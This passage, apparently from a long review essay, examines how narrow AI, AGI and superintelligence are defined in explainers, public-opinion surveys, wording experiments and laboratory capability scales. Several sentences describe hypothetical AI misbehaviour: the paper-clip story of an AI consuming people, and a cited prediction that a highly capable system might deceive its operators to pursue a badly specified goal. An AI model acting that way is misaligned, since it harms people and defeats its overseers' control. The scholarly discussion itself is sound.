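Only the Scientific American reviewer makes AGI the main worry. The others link extinction only to superintelligence, as does Network Interview, a technology site whose comparison table lists "ethical concerns" for AGI and "existential risk" for ASI. If surveys find that people expect to lose control only of a superintelligence, people may have learned this from pages like these. None of the texts in the table calls narrow AI harmless, though Urban comes close, so someone who concludes that a system is safe because it is narrow is going further than any of them.

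The explainers agree much more about where present systems belong. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, as it stood in September 2026, said that narrow AI is the only type that exists. It called AGI "nothing more than a theoretical concept" and super AI "strictly theoretical". It classed ChatGPT as narrow AI on the grounds that it is "limited to the single task of text-based chat".

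Chat is no more a single task than e-mail is. People use it to translate letters, find bugs in programs and ask about their rights as tenants, and nobody would say that a lawyer who works by e-mail has only one skill. TechTalks had used a similar argument in 2017, when it described the self-driving car as several narrow AIs working in coordination. A writer can classify almost any system as narrow AI, either by treating its abilities as one task or by describing it as a group of narrow systems.

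Calling ChatGPT narrow also conflicts with IBM's own introduction, which says that deep learning, the method behind such chatbots, lets applications learn new tasks and make decisions without human intervention. The same page later defines narrow AI as unable to perform outside its defined task. General-purpose chatbots are too broad to fit that definition, but that alone does not make them general AI, because a system can take on many kinds of work without matching people at most of them.

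IBM has probably neglected to update its page rather than deliberately kept the old text. The page still lists Bard among current tools, although Google dropped that name for its chatbot in early 2024, and it claims that generative AI cannot put artwork or essays in context. But it carried a banner for a 2026 report, and readers cannot easily tell that the text underneath is older. SlashGear's *How Close Are We To AI Superintelligence*, from 2025 or later, also classes all present AI as narrow, "from chatbots to self-driving cars". An online lesson, FreeAcademy's *Types of AI*, labels the three categories "Today", "Future goal" and "Science fiction".

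IBM describes super AI as having emotions, needs, beliefs and desires of its own. Bostrom's definition requires none of these, and the machine in the best-known disaster story has no feelings about people. In the version Urban told at Wharton, engineers tell an AI to make paper clips, and it becomes smarter than they are and uses the atoms in their bodies as raw material. Someone who learned the category from IBM's page might watch for a machine that resents its makers and overlook one that harms people while carrying out its assigned task.

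### A false continuum or a useful simplification

In 2022 TechTalks published *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)*, an attack on the three categories it had explained five years earlier. The article cites Urban's essay as its example of the scheme. Its author had sat through too many corporate and government presentations that opened with the categories, and wrote that "it never helps". The article's main objection is that the three terms suggest "a false continuum". It argues that they do not refer to particular technologies or areas of research, and that nobody starts by working on ANI and finishes with ASI. The author likens putting present software on a scale with two things that do not exist to comparing horses to unicorns.

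The article also cites anchoring as a cause, meaning the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information people receive. In the experiment it describes, researchers asked people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, or before or after the age of 140. Both numbers are absurd, yet the first group guessed an average age of 50 and the second 67. By analogy, a presentation that mentions ASI could distort how an audience judges an ordinary product, even if everyone there thinks ASI is nonsense. That is possible, but guessing a number is very different from judging a technology, and the analogy doesn't show which way the audience's judgment would shift. A chatbot might look harmless next to a superintelligence, or it might look like the first step towards one.

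Some of the article has aged badly. It assumes that AGI will not exist, and much of its scorn depends on that assumption. It criticizes Bostrom for not explaining how to build an AGI, but his claim is about what would happen after somebody built one. It also describes Searle's weak AI as a narrow imitation of intelligence, which repeats the confusion between weak and narrow AI that the three-part scheme had helped to spread. The article's objection to the continuum still holds, because it would apply even if companies built an AGI tomorrow. A single line cannot show that a system has become broader without becoming better at any one thing, or that it is brilliant at mathematics and poor at routine office work.

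Companies reached general-purpose chatbots by training single models on enormous amounts of varied text, and the models turned out to be able to do many things. This first step of the sequence did not go as either Urban or the White House had described it, since companies did not combine narrow products or have to wait decades. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter that reproduces a drawing from Urban's essay, says it is difficult to see how such AI is "not already 'general'". It says the contrast with "narrow" arose when people began to use "AI" for models that did one job, such as reading handwriting. Bess, writing in 2020, had expected a "gradual, messy" series of improvements, but he kept the idea of a threshold after which machines could begin improving themselves, and he called superintelligence the logical culmination.

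The scheme is arguably useful for teaching. "AI" covers so much that beginners need some way to divide it up, and most need to learn first that a program which plays superb chess may be unable to do anything else. The Open University page uses the three types to correct a misconception. It asks learners whether "AI" makes them think of a voice assistant or a robot from a film, and later asks which of the types people really use. This separates existing products from forecasts, which is useful for learners who have seen films like *The Terminator*. One reader who commented on the 2022 article defended the term "AGI" on similar grounds. He conceded that it has no clean definition, but said it should at least mean AI that is "not limited to a well constrained domain", which is a condition people can check.

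Another commenter, who had read hundreds of AI research papers, could not recall one that used all three terms. Categories for beginners are often simpler than those experts use, and this is no great fault. Schoolchildren learn about solids, liquids and gases without hearing that physicists recognise other states of matter. Those categories still fit water, but the AI categories, which sorted almost every product of 2015 correctly, now misplace ChatGPT, the product most people have used. A teacher who keeps them has to call ChatGPT either narrow, which is wrong about its breadth, or an AGI, which implies that it matches people at nearly everything.

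Some writers have responded by adding categories. *The Case for Artificial Expert Intelligence (AXI)*, a forum post prompted by the language model GPT-2, criticized the media for reducing AI to narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. It proposed another category between narrow and general, for systems that can learn broadly within one field. Its author disclaimed any expertise. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence*, part of a campaigning essay, divides general-purpose AI into "human-competitive" systems, which perform a broad range of tasks as well as a typical professional, and "expert-competitive" ones, which match human experts. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems that surpass what large groups of top experts could do together. This is a much stricter definition than Urban's, which includes a computer "just a little smarter than a human", so readers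 of the two essays could agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence.

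## First surveys and wording experiments, 2018 to 2022

Two detailed surveys from before ChatGPT asked people about very capable AI without using the words "AGI" or "superintelligence". The British survey asked about computers that become "more powerful than us", and the American one asked about machines that do almost all economically useful tasks better than a typical person. In the same years, other researchers tested in experiments whether calling a machine by different names, such as "robot", "algorithm" or "computer program", changes what people think of it.

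### Eight hopes and fears in Britain

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel and weighted the answers to match the UK population. Of them, 85 percent had heard of AI. The researchers asked them how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 wrote an answer. Of those 622, 42 percent gave a plausible definition, which meant any mention of computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, and 25 percent mentioned robots. Since many people wrote nothing, only about a quarter of the whole sample gave a plausible definition.

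Nearly 8 percent of the responses expressed anxiety, and 36 answers were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". The researchers did not report whether anyone distinguished narrow AI from more general kinds.

They then gave everyone a definition of AI and showed them eight statements about what it might do, four intended as hopes and four as fears. People rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and again from unlikely to likely. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned or unlikely, and scores of 8 to 10 count as excited or likely.

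| What AI might do | Concerned | Excited | Unlikely | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 13% | 29% | 5% | 48% |
| Let people live forever | 21% | 25% | 28% | 19% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 34% | 17% | 7% | 42% |
| Become the perfect friend | 30% | 11% | 26% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 38% | 8% | 30% | 12% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 45% | 7% | 16% | 30% |
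| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 51% | 8% | 12% | 35% |
| Make people prefer AI's company to other people's | 51% | 8% | 25% | 18% |

Only an easier life and living forever excited more people than they worried. Even the perfect friend, which the researchers had meant as a hope, worried almost three times as many people as it excited.

The statement about computers becoming more powerful than people comes closest to superintelligence. It worried many people, and more thought it likely than unlikely. But slightly more people worried about machines replacing people in jobs and relationships, or about people coming to prefer AI's company. This is weak evidence against the first of the four predictions, that people will rate higher categories as more dangerous. It is weak because the statement about powerful computers leaves open what they would do with their power, while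 the one about replacement combines the loss of work, friends and social life.

Cave and colleagues also asked about control in a different sense, whether people could influence how AI develops, and 61.8 percent said no. Many older people blamed their age. "Who is going to listen to an 80 year old?" wrote one. Others thought that technology advances whatever anyone does. About 30 percent complained that nobody asks for their views, and about as many felt shut out because they lacked technical knowledge. Respondents saw companies, scientists and governments as being in charge.

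These answers are about power among humans. Someone can be certain that a company could switch off its AI but would never ask her opinion. The 61.8 percent therefore doesn't show how many people thought AI itself would escape control. One person expressed that fear when describing AI, writing that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over", but the survey had no question measuring how many agreed.

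### What Americans expected from high-level machine intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov conducted in June 2018. They worked at the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". This definition is close to AGI, but it leaves out abilities with no economic value and requires machines only to beat the median human at each task.

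The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 put the chance at 50 percent only by 2061, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the same report. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers by the method used for the researchers' answers, the public's forecast reached 50 percent by 2026.

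The researchers' survey used a stricter definition, which required machines to be better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained so large a gap. Their 2017 pilot survey had described "human-level AI" instead, and the median chance within ten years was still 44 percent. The 54 percent figure may partly reflect the layout of the question. Zhang and Dafoe warned that on another question with the same answer scale, people may have clustered around the middle option, a 40 to 60 percent chance.

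If the forecasts are even roughly sincere, they count against psychological distance as an explanation of public attitudes, because AGI can't have felt very remote to people who thought something like it would more likely than not arrive within ten years. The survey also varied distance in time directly, by asking four randomly chosen groups of about 500 people whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. One group's question gave no date, and the others specified 10, 20 or 50 years. The groups' answers differed by no more than chance would produce.

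Americans were somewhat warier of high-level machine intelligence than of AI in general. In the survey, 41 percent supported developing AI and 22 percent opposed it, while 31 percent supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27 percent opposed it. Average support was 0.24 points lower for high-level machine intelligence on a five-point scale. This fits the first prediction, but the survey had introduced AI with examples that most people would welcome, such as blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer. The label, the ability and the examples all changed between the two questions, and any of them could have lowered support.

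Respondents also judged what high-level machine intelligence would do to humanity in the long run. About 34 percent expected harm, 27 percent expected good, 21 percent expected neither and 18 percent didn't know. The 34 percent included 12 percent who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". The phrase "high-level machine intelligence" is dry and was probably new to most respondents, so people evidently did not need a frightening label to expect the worst. However, the answer option mentioned extinction, and some who chose it might not have thought of extinction themselves.

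Early in the survey, before any mention of high-level machine intelligence, each person rated five of 15 global risks. On average, people gave harm from AI a 45 percent chance of occurring within ten years, tied with harm from synthetic biology for the lowest on the list. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* offers two explanations. Americans may not have seen AI as a substantial global risk, or they may have expected the danger to come later, from more advanced machines.

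The same chapter calculates that if all the risk within ten years came from high-level machine intelligence, which people gave a 54 percent chance of existing by then, their answers would imply about an 80 percent chance that such machines, if built, would cause global harm. Only a third of them expected high-level machine intelligence to do more harm than good. The more likely explanation seems to be that the assumption is wrong and people also saw danger in far less capable AI. But both figures could be right, since a technology can cause a disaster and still do good on balance.

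Respondents' views on particular problems support this. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that, on average, they saw a 69 percent chance that AI-assisted surveillance would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. They gave the same chance to the spread of fake and harmful content online, and 67 percent to data privacy problems. Narrow AI is enough to cause all three, so these ratings count against the second prediction, that people will treat present AI as safe because it is narrow. However, the survey supplied the list of problems, and people might not have named them unprompted.

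### Which machines the words bring to mind

Zhang and Dafoe randomly gave each person one of four terms (artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics) without defining it. People then picked which of ten products and machines used that technology. All ten used AI or machine learning.

Among the people asked which items used "artificial intelligence", 64 percent picked social robots, 63 percent picked virtual assistants such as Siri and 56 percent picked driverless cars. Only 36 percent picked Google Search, 29 percent Google Translate and 28 percent recommendations from Netflix or Amazon. Changing the term changed the answers for all ten items except social robots. For instance, 65 percent of the people asked about automation said industrial robots used it, but only 40 percent of those asked about AI said they used AI.

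The full results in GovAI's *Appendix B* also show that the public did not relate machine learning to AI as specialists do. To specialists, machine learning is one way of building AI, so anything that uses machine learning also uses AI. But 45 percent of the people asked about machine learning said Google Search uses it, while only 36 percent of those asked about AI said the same. For recommendations, the figures were 38 and 28 percent.

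Carelessness explains some of the low numbers. Even among people asked about robotics, only 68 percent picked industrial robots, and those who took the survey too quickly or too slowly tended to pick fewer items. But carelessness does not explain the differences between the terms, because careless people should have been spread evenly across the four groups.

GovAI mentions another possible cause, the "AI effect", in which people stop counting a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace. This matters for the second prediction because someone who doesn't think of Google Search as AI may be relaxed about it without ever having thought of it as narrow. If a survey then asked how worried she was about "AI", she would answer with robots and driverless cars in mind.

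In the survey's other test of these words, the label made no detectable difference. The survey asked randomly chosen groups whether AI, robots, or AI and robots together are "technologies that require careful management". For AI, 84 percent agreed, compared with 82 percent for each of the other two. On a scale from −2 to 2, robots scored an average of 0.09 points lower than AI, with a standard error of 0.05, so a large effect is very unlikely. But the question was poorly suited to detecting one. Hardly anyone thinks a powerful technology should be managed carelessly, and with more than four in five people already agreeing, a more alarming word could not raise the share much.

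### Anxiety, trust and the name of the machine

In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon (2020) first collected words that 705 people associated with AI. In a second study, with 552 people, they tested how such words affected anxiety about AI. People viewed computers more favourably than "robots" or "new technologies".

The account in the Cognitive Science Society's proceedings is a one-page abstract. It calls the effect "unprecedented" but gives no averages or effect sizes, so it shows the direction of the difference but not its size. Research on dread and unfamiliar risks would predict that direction, since computers are the most familiar of the three. People may also have good reason to be more nervous about a robot than a computer, because a robot can move around the room.

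The most informative experiments of the period are in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022). In the first experiment, 397 people recruited online, most of them British, each rated one of ten terms with no description of what the machine did. One set of questions measured, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether people thought humans could control the machine. "Computer" scored 4.22, "robot" 3.93, "computer program" 3.91 and "artificial intelligence" 3.52. The choice of term accounted for 14 percent of the variation in these answers.

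Of all the results from before ChatGPT, this one comes closest to testing whether a label affects beliefs about control. Calling something AI made it seem less controllable than calling it a computer, though people still leaned towards thinking that humans could control it. Fear of runaway machines cannot be the whole explanation, because "machine learning" scored 3.38 and "decision support system" 3.37, slightly lower than AI, and films about runaway machines don't feature decision support systems. People who were unsure what a term meant may have answered near the middle of the scale. "Robot", which has a long history in such films, scored well above AI.

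Langer and colleagues also asked whether the machine would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. None of the nine other terms produced significantly different answers from "AI". The researchers suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to treat every term as meaning "not a human", which would hide differences between the terms.

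The second experiment, with 622 people, added a description of what the machine did. In one version, a machine analyses the content and tone of an employee named Chris's calls with customers and decides, without human intervention, how well he has performed. In another, it decides which part of a factory's machinery he should check. The researchers changed only the name of the decision-maker, using six terms for a machine and, for comparison, "a manager". People rated how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted it to be a good one.

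The table sets these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, beside the ratings of controllability from the first experiment.

| Name | Controllable (1–5) | Fair to judge calls (1–7) | Trusted to judge calls (1–7) | Fair to assign checks (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.52 | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 |
| Computer program | 3.91 | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 |
| Robot | 3.93 | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 |
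| Automated system | 3.64 | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 |
| Algorithm | 3.69 | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.43 | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 |
| Manager | not asked | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 |

When the machine evaluated Chris's calls, participants rated it lowest for both fairness and trust if it was called "artificial intelligence". Calling it a "sophisticated statistical model" instead raised trust ratings by 1.19 points, or roughly one standard deviation, which is a large effect for a change of name. Calling it an "algorithm" raised fairness ratings by about half a standard deviation.

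The result for the statistical model is the most reliable. The results for "algorithm" and for trust in a "robot" were statistically significant by the usual test, but would not be after correcting for the number of comparisons. The word "sophisticated" in the winning label may also explain part of its advantage, because it tells people that the model is good.

The name "computer program" did not do significantly better than "AI," but each name had only 40 to 48 people per story. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for "computer program." The researchers also measured procedural justice with seven questions, such as whether the procedure was free of bias, and found no effect of the name.

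Trust and perceived controllability did not go together. In the first experiment, participants rated "statistical model" among the least controllable of the ten terms. In the second, participants trusted a statistical model more than any other machine to judge Chris's calls. Evidence that a label increases trust therefore doesn't show that people think humans have more control over the machine.

The machine's task mattered much more than its name. People rated AI's fairness at 3.00 when it judged Chris's calls and 5.62 when it assigned his checks, a gap more than twice as large as any between two names for the machine. When the machine assigned checks, fairness ratings were similar for all the names, and "statistical model" went from the highest-rated machine name to the lowest. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people pay more attention to a name when the use of a machine surprises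 or bothers them.

The second experiment partly repeated a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who had found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot". With the other four terms, people trusted the machine significantly less than the manager. A researcher's choice of word could therefore determine whether a study seems to confirm an earlier one. But word choice can't fully explain the difference from Lee's result, because one of the four terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used.

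### Why these experiments do not compare AGI with superintelligence

Langer and colleagues could swap "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" without changing the facts, because all three can accurately name the software that judges Chris's calls. "AGI" and "superintelligence" differ in meaning, so if a story about Chris replaced "AGI" with "superintelligence", readers would also learn that the machine was far cleverer. They might then trust it more or fear it more, and either could be a sensible response to new information.

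Fairness to an employee is also a very different outcome from human extinction. The effect of a name changed between two office tasks, so there is little reason to assume that it would carry over to a question about survival. The stories were only a few sentences long, and Langer and colleagues expect that names would matter less if people knew more about the system, such as how often its predictions are correct. Someone who reads a full definition of AGI has much less need to guess what the abbreviation implies.

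A fair test is still possible, because some machines would count as superintelligences under Urban's loose definition but only as AGIs under stricter ones. A researcher could describe one machine that slightly outperforms the best experts at nearly everything, call it an AGI for half the participants and a superintelligence for the rest, and ask both groups whether people could shut it down. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, far smaller than the largest that Langer and colleagues found.

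## Laboratories' scales of general capability, 2023 to 2026

AI laboratories also use the terms AGI and superintelligence, but since 2023 their researchers have increasingly treated general ability as a matter of degree. Google DeepMind has a grid with several levels of AGI and a separate scale for how independently a system works. OpenAI has a one-sentence definition and a five-level scale. Other researchers have proposed percentage scores, profiles of strengths and weaknesses, and a measure based on how long a task takes a person. AGI starts at different points on these scales, and some have no such point.

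### Google DeepMind's grid

The grid by Morris and colleagues has rows for levels of performance and two columns for breadth, narrow and general. To count as general, a system must do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes tasks to human workers |
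| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
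| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | None yet (superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, the scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a program's English prose is compared only with that of people who can read and write English fluently. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may still be superhuman at a few.

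Narrow AI, as the public uses the term, fills the whole narrow column of the table. Superintelligence is the bottom cell of the general column, and AGI takes up the four cells above it. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best fits many earlier definitions of AGI, but that OpenAI's definition is closer to "Virtuoso AGI", two levels up. One person may therefore use "AGI" to mean a machine as good as the median professional, while another uses it to mean one better than 99 professionals in 100.

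At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time were already AGIs. Agüera y Arcas still thinks so. "We got AGI when we started to have language", he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a 2026 article in Scientific American. He reasons that predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a model that does it well can handle an open-ended range of requests. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but thought it had to come with performance, since a model that writes code unreliably isn't yet general enough in any useful sense. Their grid classed the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". It replaces the question of whether AGI exists with the question of which level it has reached, which is easier to make progress on.

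The bottom row, Level 0, fits the scheme poorly. Morris and colleagues put calculator software there because they don't count it as AI, even though it beats everyone at arithmetic. Musser, by contrast, calls pocket calculators superhuman but narrow.

Morris and colleagues grade a system on what it can do, not how it does it, so neither consciousness nor humanlike thinking affects its grade. Because they grade potential rather than actual use, a system able to do a lawyer's work would get credit for that ability even if the law forbade it to practise.

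They did not supply a test or specify which tasks a general system must master. They guessed only that the required share of tasks would be very high but below 100 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses ways of settling claims about AGI, gives the grid only partial credit on this point because the grid comes with requirements for future tests but no test that anyone could run.

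### Placing Stockfish and GPT-6 Astra

Stockfish, which beats every human player at its only game, is simple to place as "Superhuman Narrow AI".

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. It is harder to place, though it clearly belongs in the general column because it does mathematics, writes software and operates other programs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects its test results, including 97.6 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

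These scores are percentages of tasks, but the grid uses percentiles of people. A score of 72.6 percent would be poor if the median office worker scored 95 percent and outstanding if she scored 40. One result does compare Astra with people. In ARC-AGI-3, a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions, and Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. That suggests at least Competent performance at something close to learning a new skill.

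"Competent AGI" is a reasonable estimate for Astra overall, but Morris and colleagues give two rules that could lead to different answers. Under the first, a system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. Under the second, identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not an AGI at that level. The directors of the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's new forum for debate about AGI, wrote in September 2026 that current systems still failed at some basic tasks, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). A few such failures would not disqualify Astra under the first rule, but under the second they could leave it at "Emerging AGI", the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023.

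### Why autonomy has its own scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by how a person and an AI divide the work. For each level of autonomy, they estimate the capability at which people could probably use AI that way successfully, and they list risks that level would introduce.

| Autonomy | Division of work | Capability probably needed | Risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | None | Existing risks |
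| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and hands over dull parts | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Both set goals and coordinate as equals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads and a person guides it | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
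| 5. Agent | AI works with full autonomy | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misaligned goals, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues argue that capability makes a harm possible, while the interface, task, setting and user largely determine whether it happens. Suppose a company uses a model to prepare payments. A bookkeeper who approves each one can catch a wrong account number, but if the same model pays suppliers on its own, the money is gone before anyone checks. Developers can therefore reduce some dangers by limiting a system's independence, and Morris and colleagues stress that people might build an AGI and decide not to let it act autonomously.

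In "Levels of AGI" (2023), risk still depends a good deal on capability. Below "Expert AGI", the paper attributes harm mostly to what people do with AI. At "Expert AGI", it predicts economic disruption as machines become good enough to replace workers in one industry after another. It places many of the worries about human extinction at "Virtuoso AGI" and superintelligence, where a system that outperforms its operators at most things might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Someone who expects people to lose control only of very advanced AI therefore holds a view close to the paper's.

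"Levels of AGI" does not treat danger as rising steadily with capability, though. Reaching "Expert AGI" would probably reduce the risk that a system gets its task wrong. The order in which a system acquires skills could also matter, since one that learned a lot of chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous. A single overall level would hide that combination, which is one reason for developers to also have safeguards triggered by particular capabilities.

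The forecasts about autonomy have held up less well than the argument. In 2023, Morris and colleagues described AI agents as "not yet unlocked". In March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper with three of the same authors, described modern systems as having tools, acting on their environments and sometimes calling on other AI systems. These systems are not fully autonomous agents in the table's sense, which assumes that the AI acts as people intend without constant oversight. But companies evidently gave models considerable independence before reaching "Virtuoso AGI", so some of the risks at the bottom of the table could arrive before the capability listed beside them.

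### OpenAI's definition and its five levels

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition includes autonomy, a system that did excellent work but needed a person to approve every step might not qualify. On DeepMind's grid, the same system could be an AGI that people had chosen to supervise closely.

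Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on what systems can do, and they see economic value as a possible measure. They object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that the definition seems to require companies to deploy a system before it can count as AGI. The definition also leaves unclear whether "work" includes physical jobs. If it does, a machine would need to outperform people at much of plumbing, nursing and farming. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

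In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a ladder of five levels:

1. **Chatbots** hold a conversation.
2. **Reasoners** solve problems at a human level.
3. **Agents** take actions on a user's behalf.
4. **Innovators** help with invention.
5. **Organisations** do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI executives told staff that the company was at the first level and close to the second. The scale is easier to remember than DeepMind's grid, but it ranks different kinds of progress in a single order. Moving from reasoner to agent adds independence, while moving from agent to innovator adds originality. Progress need not follow that order. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model generated the proof,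 and Astra formalised and verified it. Finding such a proof is innovator-level work. Yet Astra, which is less capable than the model that generated the proof, still failed more than a quarter of the agent-level computer-use tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced "the AGI era" when he discussed Astra that month, and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or a test, so OpenAI's charter and ladder had not settled the question even for its own president. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, thought the announcements premature. He told the Financial Times that he did not think Astra met OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese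 report of the interview.

By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were discussing levels of capability above the human level. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent a superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Under their proposal, superintelligence covers a range of levels, and people decide how far up to go.

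### AGI in the Microsoft agreement

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its valuable commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

The parties to such a contract need a yes-or-no answer, which the charter's definition could hardly provide. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement from the previous year had used profit as the criterion. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. A court could check that figure, but it measures neither breadth nor intelligence. A narrow system might meet the criterion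 by designing a few extremely successful drugs, while a highly intelligent general system might not if competitors gave away something similar.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies confirmed in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

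Two months later the companies revised the deal again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030. The payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted wording that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says so outright.

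If they are right, Brockman could declare in September that AGI had arrived without changing what either company owed the other. OpenAI gave greater predictability as a reason for the new terms, and a company can plan around a date more easily than around a panel's verdict on AGI.

### Minimal AGI, cognitive profiles and a percentage score

In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode from December 2025, Legg described his own three-point scale, which runs from "minimal AGI" through full AGI to superintelligence. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have achieved, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

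He also proposed a test, which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises. A system would first have to pass a suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then search for weak points for months, and it would qualify if they found none.

Minimal AGI is easier to reach than "Competent AGI" in that the system is compared with ordinary people instead of skilled ones, but harder in that it may have no gaps. A model that outperformed most accountants and programmers but could not do some everyday reasoning might be a Competent AGI and still fall short of minimal AGI. This would explain why Legg thought it too early to announce AGI in 2026 even though AI was solving famous mathematical problems. In September he still estimated a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. On 25 November he put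 the chance at over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, of which Legg is also an author, starts to fill the gap that the 2023 grid left. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testing would have three stages:

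1. Run the AI on many tasks for each faculty, using tasks that it could not have seen in training and that outsiders have checked.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the AI outperforms.

The result is a profile with ten bars, one for each faculty. An AI might beat 99 percent of people at reasoning but only 20 percent at social cognition. According to the paper, a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty is likely to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The comparison group is now adults in general, whereas Morris and colleagues in 2023 used adults with the relevant skill. It is much easier, for example, to beat half of all adults at contract law than to beat half of all lawyers.

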